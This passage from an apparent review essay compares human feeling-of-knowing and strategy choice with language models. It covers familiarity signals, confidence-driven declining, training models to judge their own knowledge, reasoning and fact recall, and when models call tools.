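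Small changes to a name could switch the signal from known to unknown. The known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, while the unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. In these examples, at least, the signal depended on the whole name, not just its familiar parts.

Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made the model decline far fewer. Strengthening the known-name feature had only a slight effect. As in Claude, the changes were very large, about twice the size of the hidden state. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

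The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, which had not yet learned to chat or decline questions, yet their features affected the chat version. So chat training probably used a signal that already existed. The unknown-name feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, and that attention carries facts about the name to the end of the question. A strong unknown-name signal in Gemma may therefore interfere with recall itself, whereas in Reder's account of people, low familiarity makes searching memory seem not worthwhile.

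### Recognizing a name and acting on it

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether familiarity comes in degrees in models, as it does in people. The study used the names of 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, sorted into ten groups by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. Probes read the hidden state at the last token of a question about each name.

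In the largest model from each of four families, the probes distinguished real names from invented ones with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93. Spelling may explain part of this, since a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79. The probe's score also rose with popularity, but mainly in models with extra training on Polish text, where the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.57, compared with at most 0.11 in the other models. The correlation was 0.10 for Mistral-NeMo-12B and 0.28 for a version with further Polish training, so more exposure to Polish text seems to make familiarity more a matter of degree.

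Only one of the four models, Gemma-4-12B, declined to answer any questions. In an experiment with athletes, it declined 24% of questions about well-known ones and 73% of questions about obscure or invented ones. Pushing its hidden states in the "unfamiliar" direction raised the rate for well-known athletes to 100%, while pushing them in the "familiar" direction lowered the rate for the others to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies. Pushes of the same size in random directions never made it decline in Polish and often reduced its output to nonsense. But Brzezinka calculated the direction from the same athletes used in the test and applied it throughout the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control refusals, but doesn't show that the model normally uses it to decide whether to answer.

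The other three models each gave 1,600 answers and never declined, although probes could identify the invented names from the models' hidden states. Gemma declined more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities. A familiarity signal therefore does not determine behaviour by itself. The three models that always answered are at the opposite extreme from some people in the arithmetic experiments, who almost never chose to retrieve for one of the operators, however familiar the problem.

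### Does confidence make a model hold back?

A model could also decide based on its confidence in a particular answer. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this with a game in which models could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. The goal was to maximize the team's correct answers, so a model should have kept the questions it was likely to get right.

Many models were somewhat more likely to keep a question if they had answered it correctly in an earlier test. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's length and topic, this correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models. It reached nearly 0.5 for the best model when Ackerman replaced correctness with the uncertainty in the model's earlier answer probabilities.

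Visible signs of a question's difficulty often predicted whether a model would pass on it at least as well as the model's confidence did, but these signs could mislead. For example, several models passed more often on questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose well enough for the team to beat its better member working alone, and only on two of the four question sets. The links between confidence and the choices are correlations, so they do not show that confidence caused the choices.

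Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) went further in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by changing the signal. They gave four models 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four possible answers. They measured confidence as the probability of the model's chosen answer, corrected for overconfidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline.

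OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than the difficulty of the question or its wording did. The relationship roughly follows

*P*(decline) = σ[(*T* − *C*)/τ]

where *C* is the confidence, *T* is a threshold of about 77% and τ, about 20 points, determines how gradual the change is. At 77% confidence, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or decline. At 97% it declines about 27% of the time, and at 57% about 73%. The formula has almost the same form as the rule for choosing to retrieve in SAC, the model of human choice.

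To test whether confidence affects how often a model declines to answer, Kumaran and colleagues calculated a direction in Gemma 3 27B from 25 questions it answered with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, all correctly. They then added small amounts of this direction to the model's hidden states, at most 6% of their size. The model declined 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model used its confidence.

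The experiment clearly shows that the direction controls whether Gemma declines, but it is less clear that confidence is the reason. "High confidence" here meant that the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than the option to decline, so the direction may partly represent a preference for declining. The 67% figure has the same weakness because it comes from a measure that includes the probability of declining, and Gemma declines whenever that probability is the highest.

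Another of their experiments avoids this problem by telling the models what threshold to use. GPT-4o declined more often as the stated threshold rose, and less often when its confidence, measured without the option to decline, was high. But it did not follow the instruction exactly. When it was 80% confident, it declined half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

In Gemma, this confidence signal appeared late. A probe of the hidden state explained almost none of the variation in the model's confidence at the end of the question, but up to 58% after the four possible answers. The signal is therefore closer to the answer strength that Siegler and Shrager's confidence criterion tests than to Reder's feeling of knowing, which comes from the question. The signal also predicted whether Gemma's answer was right only modestly well, with an AUROC of 0.62.

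### Asking a model whether it can answer

The simplest way to get a feeling of knowing from a model is to ask it whether it knows the answer. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, did this in one conversation and asked for the answer itself in another. They scored the models with

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model says "yes" to questions it gets right, and the false alarm rate is how often it says "yes" to questions it gets wrong. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 50% has a *d*′ of about 1, and a model whose two rates are equal has a *d*′ of 0.

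On trivia questions, GPT 5.2 scored 0.94, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. Park and colleagues treat a score of about 0.5 as low and about 1 as moderate. Claude said it did not know the answer to 18% of the questions, but answered 82% of those questions correctly.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied what happens to this judgment when a model learns something new. They asked models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and calculated a score from the probabilities of the two replies:

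*J* = *P*(yes) / [*P*(yes) + *P*(no)]

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, *J* is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A useful *J* should be higher for questions the model answers correctly than for those it gets wrong, and AUROC can measure how consistently it is.

To find where the judgment forms, Fu and colleagues corrupted a model's internal representation of a question's subject, then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time. Restoring layers about two-thirds of the way through the model best recovered the original judgment. The effect peaked at about the same relative depth in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used the same method on GPT models and located stored facts about a third of the way through.

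This fits the idea that a model first recalls information and then assesses it. But the two peaks come from different models, and we would also expect a late peak for any reply the model is about to write. Changing the labels from "yes" and "no" to numbers or letters hardly moved the peak, so it is at least not specific to those two words.

### When training changes what a model knows

Fu and colleagues trained seven models on trivia questions with their answers and tested them on other trivia questions. All seven became more accurate, but in six, *J* became worse at separating the questions the model could answer from those it could not. The last column shows the effect of further training the models on the yes-or-no judgment.

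| Model | Correct answers | AUROC of *J* | AUROC after judgment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 → 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 → 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 → 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 → 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 → 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 → 0.793 | 0.839 |
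| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 → 0.634 | 0.735 |

Some of the declines are small, and two of the models could barely judge their own knowledge to begin with. Because the test questions were not in the training set, the gains in accuracy may come partly from better ways of answering rather than from new facts.

In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the questions it had trained on. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 87%, while the AUROC of *J* fell from 0.70 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. If the model's judgment had merely lagged behind its new knowledge, it would still have responded "no" to questions it had just learned to answer. Instead, it responded "yes" to almost every question. The training may have done more general damage, since similar training in another comparison cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 80% to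 37%.

Fu and colleagues therefore also tried MEMIT, a method that inserts facts by editing the model's weights. After they inserted 200 facts, the model's accuracy on them rose from 3.5% to 64%, and the AUROC of *J* fell from 0.594 to 0.553. This is weak evidence because the first AUROC is based on only seven correct answers. On 1,000 unrelated questions, the AUROC fell only from 0.726 to 0.709.

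Their proposed repair has three stages. In the first, the model writes its own answers, and the researchers correct only the wrong words. If it names Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, they replace the name with Jane Austen and train the model on that name alone. This changes the rest of its behaviour less than ordinary training does.

During the first stage, the researchers save several versions of the model. In the second, they check which questions each version can answer and train a separate set of weights to output "yes" for those questions and "no" for the rest. The correct output for the same question may be "no" for an early version and "yes" for a later one, so the model can't do well just by memorizing an output for each question.

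The third stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes brief reasoning, indicates whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it can't. It earns 2 points for outputting "yes" and answering correctly, and loses 1 point for declining a question it could have answered. On a question it can't answer, it loses 2 points for outputting "yes" and answering incorrectly, and earns half a point for declining with a valid explanation.

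The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions that were not in the training set.

| Version | Correct answers | AUROC of *J* | "Yes" when wrong | "No" when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| After corrected answers | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| After judgment training | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

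The row for corrected answers is better evidence that a model's knowledge can change without a matching change in its judgment of what it knows. On the questions used in training, this stage raised accuracy from 68% to 97%, while the AUROC of *J* fell from 0.70 to 0.58. Unlike ordinary training, it did not reduce accuracy on other trivia questions.

The full repair improved the judgment considerably, although the model still output "yes" for 43% of the questions it got wrong. An existing method, EliCal, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model, so the repair is mainly useful when a model's knowledge changes. Over three rounds of new facts, a judgment retrained each round stayed close to 0.80, while one trained only in the first round fell to 0.75. The approach may not suit every model, since two Llama 2 models stayed at chance even after training directly on the judgment.

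### Familiar questions and known answers

In Schunn and colleagues' experiments, people became more willing to search their memory as a problem became more familiar, even without a matching increase in knowledge. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, knowledge increased but the judgment of knowing did not. These different results both suggest that a feeling of knowing does not directly reflect what memory contains.

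Schwartz and Metcalfe found with pairs of words that people can also gain knowledge without a stronger feeling of knowing. The models had a different problem, because training made them worse at telling what they knew from what they didn't.

Conversely, *J* can rise without any gain in knowledge. Fu and colleagues put short texts before 1,460 trivia questions, using a model already trained to make this judgment. *J* averaged 0.60 for the questions alone, 0.18 after unrelated words and 0.67 after related ones. False statements related to the question raised it to 0.77, although accuracy fell slightly, from 40.8% to 39.7%. On questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts, *J* averaged 0.41 when the wrong answers were least consistent and 0.81 when they were most consistent. Koriat's participants likewise became more confident when they recalled more letters, including wrong ones.

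Adding words to a prompt is not the same as making a question familiar through training, however. To match the human experiments, researchers would have to vary how often a model sees a question separately from how often it sees the answer. They could use invented facts and three kinds of question:

| Question | Times in training | Times with its answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 28 |
| B | 28 | 8 |
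| C | 8 | 8 |

If *J* were higher for B than for C, the likely reason would be exposure to the question, because the model would have seen both answers equally often. A difference between A and B would suggest that exposure to the answer affects *J*. The researchers would also need to check accuracy, in case the extra exposure to B helped the model remember its answer. When a question appeared alone, they would have to exclude the text after it from training, so that the model did not learn to leave the question unanswered. The same design, with long multiplications instead of invented facts, could show whether a familiar problem makes a model answer at once when it should work the answer out.

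No published study appears to have done this with a language model, although several come close. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares well-known fictional characters and places with newly invented ones, but it estimates how often models have seen them rather than controlling it. Park and colleagues taught models fictional facts and then trained them to judge their knowledge of other, real facts. The models also got better at judging their knowledge of the fictional facts, which they had not been trained to do. But they had learned the fictional questions and answers together.

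Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on questions and answers about some invented people but not others, and recorded exactly what was in its training data. A small network then used the model's hidden states to predict whether the requested information had been in that data, had been absent or was a mixture of the two, with 67% to 69% accuracy. A second network separately estimated how reliable the model's answer was. This study comes closest to measuring exposure and knowledge independently, but the model was never trained on a question without its answer.

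## When a model writes out its reasoning, and what the writing adds

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess, decline, or write out its reasoning first. A theory from psychology describes when extra thinking is worth the effort, and researchers have begun training models on the same principle.

### Weighing accuracy against time

According to the theory of rational metareasoning, people should choose the strategy with the best balance between the accuracy it offers and the time it takes. Lieder and Griffiths, in *When to use which heuristic*, apply this idea to the choice between mental strategies, and they published a longer account in *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* (2017). They give each strategy *s* a "value of computation" for a problem *i*:

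VOC(*s*, *i*) ≈ E[*R* | *s*, *i*] − E[TC(*T*) | *s*, *i*]

*R* is the reward for the answer, *T* is the time the strategy takes, TC(*T*) is the cost of that time, and E is the expected value. The person should use the strategy with the highest VOC.

Suppose a student earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 0.01 points for each second spent. The student half-remembers answers to 7 × 8 and 47 × 86, each with a 60% chance of being right. Recalling either answer takes one second. Adding up seven eights takes 10 seconds and gives the right answer 95% of the time, while working out 47 × 86 takes 40 seconds and gives the right answer 90% of the time.

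| Problem | VOC of recall | VOC of calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 | 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |
| 47 × 86 | 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |

The student should calculate 7 × 8 but give the remembered answer to 47 × 86. A fixed confidence threshold would treat the two problems the same way, because the memories are equally reliable. If the penalty for time were halved, calculating 47 × 86 would be worth 0.70, and the student should calculate that too, even though the memory would be just as reliable as before.

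People can't know these values in advance. Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn to predict, from features of the problem, how accurate each strategy will be and how long it will take. Siegler's 1988 simulation used only each strategy's overall record when a problem was new.

To test whether people use such features, Lieder and Griffiths had 120 participants play a banker who decides which of two companies should get a loan. Participants could look only at the most reliable criterion on which the companies differed, or they could weigh all the criteria. These two strategies favoured different companies in each of the 30 decisions, and each strategy was right half the time. Always using the same one would therefore have scored 50%, but participants scored 64.6%. They may have matched the strategy to the problem or, as Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge, used a single, more complex strategy.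 Participants did not measurably improve during the experiment, so it does not show how people learn to choose.

### When to stop searching memory

People must also decide how long to keep trying to remember. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a 2024 model by Callaway and colleagues in which evidence for an answer builds up during the search and a stopping rule determines when to give up. Guided by the feeling of knowing, the rule continues the search while success is likely and ends it when success becomes unlikely.

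In a simplified version, the person considers only the next second. If a right answer earns 1 point and each second of searching loses 0.01, it is worth searching for another second as long as the chance of finding the answer in that second is above 1%. Suppose the chance starts at 5% and halves with every two seconds of failure. The person should then give up after about five seconds, or almost nine if the chance starts at 20%. In Reder's account, the feeling of knowing determines whether a search begins, and here it also determines how long the search lasts.

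Oh and Gobet argue that language models lack a monitoring step of this kind and simply start writing. They cite a finding that models which begin with a poor approach lose nearly 20% in accuracy and seldom recover. However, they have not tested their proposed remedy. Other researchers have found familiarity and confidence signals in models, which suggests that models already have some of the information such a step would need.

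### Intermediate results before the writing

A model might work out its intermediate results silently before it writes them down, in which case the writing would only report them.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) examines written reasoning with short problems such as *b* = 2 + 3, *a* = 1 + *b*. A model that writes out its reasoning produces *b* = 5, then *a* = 6. Kudo and colleagues had concluded from probes that models work out *b* only while they write. Merin shows that probes are poor evidence for or against that conclusion.

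In one test, Merin made ten copies of a word problem that differed in a single digit. A probe that compared each copy with the average of its group could identify the digit from the hidden state at the end of the question, with an average accuracy of at least 79% in each of four models. An ordinary probe, which uses one question at a time, was right only 12% to 27% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. An ordinary probe can therefore fail to detect most of the information that is present. A successful probe can also mislead, because every word that Merin varied left a trace in the hidden state, even a colour in an irrelevant sentence. A probe that seems to find the answer 5 may be detecting traces of the 2 and the 3 in the question.

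Merin then swapped hidden states between problems with different values of *b*. When the model had to answer directly, the swap covered every layer at the five positions between the end of *b*'s equation and the token before the answer. If the model had been carrying *b* forward through these positions, its answer should have changed to fit the new value. This happened in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, whereas swapping the hidden states at one of the original numbers changed the answer in 88% to 90%. The swap began after *b*'s equation, so the model could still have worked out *b* within it. In pairs with different final answers, the swap produced the other problem's answer 8% of the time, so the model may also start working out the final answer slightly before writing it.

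The model does use *b* once it has written it. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the part of the hidden state that represents the written digit changed *a* to match in 81% of pairs.

The model can use other intermediate results without writing them down. Merin asked the same model for the capital of the country in which a given city lies. The model never wrote the country's name, but replacing its internal representation of the country changed the answer 79 percentage points more often than a random replacement did. This agrees with Anthropic's findings on Dallas and Texas. At the last token of the question, a probe could still identify the country with at least 92% accuracy, but replacing the entire hidden state there had no effect on the answer. The model was no longer using the information by then, which a probe could not have shown.

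### Stored facts that a model can't reach

Models that reason before answering do better even on simple factual questions, such as the schoolteacher's birth year, where there is nothing to work out.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish facts a model has not stored (empty shelves) from facts it has stored but can't reach (lost keys). They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the text leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model, without any reasoning, was right in more than half of its attempts at either task.

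Calderon and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact only if it passed four questions, two in each direction. For example, it had to say where Oasis played their first gig, and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The researchers ran these questions with and without thinking, their term for any reasoning a model produces before it answers.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts. Models like these failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. For Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Both recall columns give percentages of the stored facts.

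| Source of the facts | Stored | Recalled without thinking | Recalled with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-visited fifth of pages | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Least-visited fifth of pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |

In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that they had not stored. Storage would probably matter less if the models were mainly deducing the answers. Calderon and colleagues compare the recovered facts to a word on the tip of the tongue, which a person may find by thinking about related things.

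However, the gap between storage and recall comes partly from how the two are defined. A model needs to pass only one of two tasks to count as having stored a fact, but must pass all four questions to count as knowing it. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 72% of the time. The introductory text, about 100 words long, may also help a model guess a fact it has not stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts.

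### How writing helps a model remember

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model seems to benefit from the extra passes through its layers, whatever the text contains. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

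The content of the reasoning also helps. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave the wrong name if it answered directly, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. These facts helped more than filler of the same length. The researchers call this effect "factual priming" and compare it to activation spreading through human memory, an idea SAC also relies on. However, the facts could still mention the right name in another context, so in some cases the model may only have had to pick it out.

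Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to related facts, but their main measure counts a question as solved if any one of up to 100 attempts succeeds. On a single attempt, most of the improvement seems to come from filler, since the model's ordinary reasoning averaged 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, only slightly higher than with filler.

Recalling related facts can also reduce accuracy, because the model may invent them. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

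Reasoning written before an answer does not show that the model worked the answer out. When Gemini was asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, it gave the wrong year, 2019, when answering directly and the correct year, 2018, after reasoning. The reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search that the model could not carry out. Repeating "Let me think." also led to 2018.

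Models may not get the full benefit of writing out their reasoning by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall of facts, although they don't need that instruction for mathematics. Further training with rewards for correct answers also improved recall.

### What reasoning models learn

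Developers usually produce a reasoning model by training a "base" model further. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) asked whether this training teaches the model new ways of reasoning or teaches it when to use the ones it already has.

Researchers sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each type, they found a direction that made the base model behave that way when added to its hidden state. The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the researchers identified which type of reasoning that model was doing and added the matching direction to the base model's hidden state.

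For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the method recovered about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base model and the reasoning model. If the base model solved 40% of problems and the reasoning model 80%, the combination would solve about 70%. The researchers needed to intervene on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models that had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, the method recovered only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use ways of reasoning it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones.

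All four models in the first group belong to one series, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all four in the second learned from DeepSeek-R1, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result. "When" here refers to moments within a solution, such as when to check a result, not to whether a model writes out any reasoning at all.

### Training a model to choose

One way to teach that decision is to turn rational metareasoning into a reward. Oh and Gobet describe a 2024 method by De Sabbata and colleagues that does this:

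reward = log *P*(answer with reasoning) − log *P*(answer without reasoning) − γ × tokens

*P* is the probability that the model gives the correct answer, and γ is the penalty for each token. Suppose γ is 0.001 and the reasoning takes 500 tokens, for a total penalty of 0.50. If the reasoning raises *P* from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2) − 0.50 = 0.89. If it raises *P* from 0.95 to 0.99, the reward is ln(0.99/0.95) − 0.50 = −0.46, so the model learns to answer such questions without writing out its reasoning.

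*AdaThinking-E* (2026) describes a model that could answer with or without reasoning. When trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning, it soon stopped reasoning altogether, however hard the question. A single token at the start of the reply determines whether the model reasons, and standard training does not credit that token separately from the hundreds that follow. *Switch-Reasoner* (2026) addresses the choice more directly by having the model attempt the same question both ways during training, much like the forced trials of the choice/no-choice method.

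Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, reward correct answers with a bonus that depends on the length of the reasoning. A direct answer earns the full bonus. An answer with *t* tokens of reasoning earns the fraction

λ = exp(−α*t*/τ)

where τ is the average number of tokens that the original model used on the question and α is 0.9 times its success rate. If the original model always solved the question, reasoning of average length keeps 41% of the bonus. If it succeeded one time in ten, the same length keeps 91%. Long reasoning therefore costs little on hard questions.

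The trained model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reasoned on about 20% of the easiest problems in the MATH-500 test and more than 70% of the hardest. The table compares it with other versions of the same small model on AIME24 (competition problems) and GSM-Plus (altered school problems). A problem counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | AIME24 solved | AIME24 tokens | GSM-Plus solved | GSM-Plus tokens |
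|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.0% | 14,195 | 79.4% | 590 |
| LC-R1 | 36.0% | 7,972 | 79.0% | 546 |
| AdaptThink | 44.7% | 5,806 | 83.6% | 716 |
| DeepScaleR | 58.0% | 8,473 | 85.4% | 1,358 |
| When2Think | 56.0% | 10,236 | 85.7% | 1,052 |

LC-R1, which shortens reasoning, lost 10 percentage points on the competition problems. When2Think gained 10 points there and used 28% fewer tokens than the original model. But DeepScaleR, which was trained on the same problems without the option to skip reasoning, scored slightly higher on AIME24 with fewer tokens, so much of When2Think's gain probably comes from practice on the training problems. Choosing whether to reason seems to help mainly on easier questions, since When2Think chose to reason on every AIME24 problem.

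Other developers use a fixed threshold, much like Siegler and Shrager's confidence criterion. The models in *StartLux-Decision* (2026) first answer in a single pass and reason only if their confidence is below 0.9. On questions like those in its training data, this rule raised the 9-billion-parameter version's accuracy by one percentage point and used an average of 596 tokens per question. Reasoning about every question did not improve accuracy further. On a separate test, DecisionPivot, the same rule raised the model's score from 22.3% to 59.9%. The model normally blends its first answer with the one it reaches after reasoning, but ignoring the first answer raised the score to 61.5%.

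Models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5 think by default, although developers can limit this or switch it off. Calderon and colleagues found that the leading models needed thinking to recall 10% to 20% of the facts. A model that skips reasoning on simple-looking questions will get many of these wrong, because a question like "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" looks just as simple when the model cannot recall the answer directly.

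## Whether a model answers directly or calls a tool

A model can't reason its way to every answer. It usually needs a tool to find the schoolteacher's birth year or calculate the trillion-scale product. Whether a call is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to be right on its own, how much the tool would help, and how much time and money the call would take.

### When a tool is worth its cost

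Suppose a right answer is worth *V* and a wrong answer is worth nothing. The model is right with probability *p* if it answers directly and with probability *q* if it uses the tool, and each call costs *c*. On average, answering directly is worth *pV* and calling the tool is worth *qV* − *c*. The model should therefore answer directly when *pV* ≥ *qV* − *c*, or

*p* ≥ *q* − *c*/*V*

For example, a model might get only 95% of a set of calculations right with a calculator because it sometimes enters the wrong numbers. If a call costs a tenth of what a right answer is worth, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so the model should answer directly whenever its chance of being right without the calculator is at least 85%. Lieder and Griffiths compare human strategies the same way, but they subtract the value of the time a strategy takes instead of the cost of a call.

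The rule works only if the model's estimate of *p* is well calibrated. Suppose the model is overconfident by 0.15. If its true chance of being right is 0.75, it estimates 0.90 and answers directly, which is worth 0.75 on average, when a call would have been worth 0.85. Its effective threshold is 0.70, so it wrongly answers directly whenever its true chance is between 0.70 and 0.85. The overconfidence does no harm on the trillion-scale product, because the model still makes a call when its estimate is 0.15. A model that is underconfident by 0.15 calls the calculator even for problems it gets right 99% of the time.

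Wrong answers can also do harm. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, each gain in accuracy counts double, and the threshold rises to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

The rule also depends on *q*. If a search engine has not indexed the one page that names the schoolteacher, the search will probably fail, so even a model that doesn't know the answer has no reason to search. *CoBRA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing methods typically call tools based on signals such as difficulty or confidence, without estimating how much the tool would help. Its method collects answers to the same question with and without the tool, as in a choice/no-choice experiment, and estimates the difference in reward.

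A model may call tools too often even if it judges its needs well. *OverAct* (2026) describes an agent (a model that acts through tools) that estimates the probability θ that a task requires a given tool. An unnecessary call costs *c*⁺ and a missed call costs *c*⁻. The expected cost of calling is (1 − θ)*c*⁺ and that of not calling is θ*c*⁻, so the agent should call when

θ > *c*⁺ / (*c*⁺ + *c*⁻)

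If missing a necessary call is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the agent should call the tool whenever θ, its estimated probability that the call is needed, is above 10%. Most of its calls near that threshold will be unnecessary, even if its estimates are perfectly calibrated.

### Needed calls and actual calls

Researchers can't tell whether a model calls tools when it needs them without knowing what it can do alone. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 4,000 arithmetic problems, from 21 + 59 to long chains of operations, and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

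Cheng and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times without tools. They labelled the tool unnecessary for a model on a question if all ten answers were right, and necessary otherwise. They then offered the model a calculator for the arithmetic questions or a search engine for the factual ones, and recorded whether it made a call. All figures in the table are percentages of the questions.

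| Model and questions | Tool needed | Needed but not called | Called but not needed | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 14.4% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 20.9% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 40.6% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, arithmetic | 52.1% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, facts | 26.3% | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% |
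| Qwen3-4B, facts | 31.3% | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 27.9% | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, facts | 27.2% | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% |

The direction of the mismatches varied by model and tool. Qwen3-8B used the calculator far too often but more often failed to search when it should have. Qwen3-4B did the reverse, and both Llama models mostly called tools too little.

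A model that never called a tool would be mismatched only on the questions where it needed one. In seven of the eight rows, that share of questions is smaller than the actual mismatch, so never calling a tool would have matched the model's needs more often than its own choices did. The models may still be better off with tools, because a missed call often leads to a wrong answer, while an unnecessary one may cost only a small fee.

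Models may also have been right to skip some of the "missed" calls. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting ten attempts in a row right (0.95¹⁰), so there is a 40% chance that the tool call is labelled "necessary". Given the numbers in the example above, the model should still answer directly. More attempts make that label more likely. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number from 5 to 15, the average share of arithmetic problems labelled as needing a tool rose from 26.2% to 34.7%.

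Unnecessary calls are hard to judge without knowing how much delay or expense a call adds. If it adds none and the calculator is more reliable than the model, the threshold rule favours calling every time, even for 7 × 8. The Llama models' missed calls are then also harder to justify, since answering directly would make sense only if the models used the calculator badly.

### From signal to call

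Cheng and colleagues next looked for the source of the mismatches. They trained one probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether it needed the tool, and another to predict whether it would call the tool. They graded both with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

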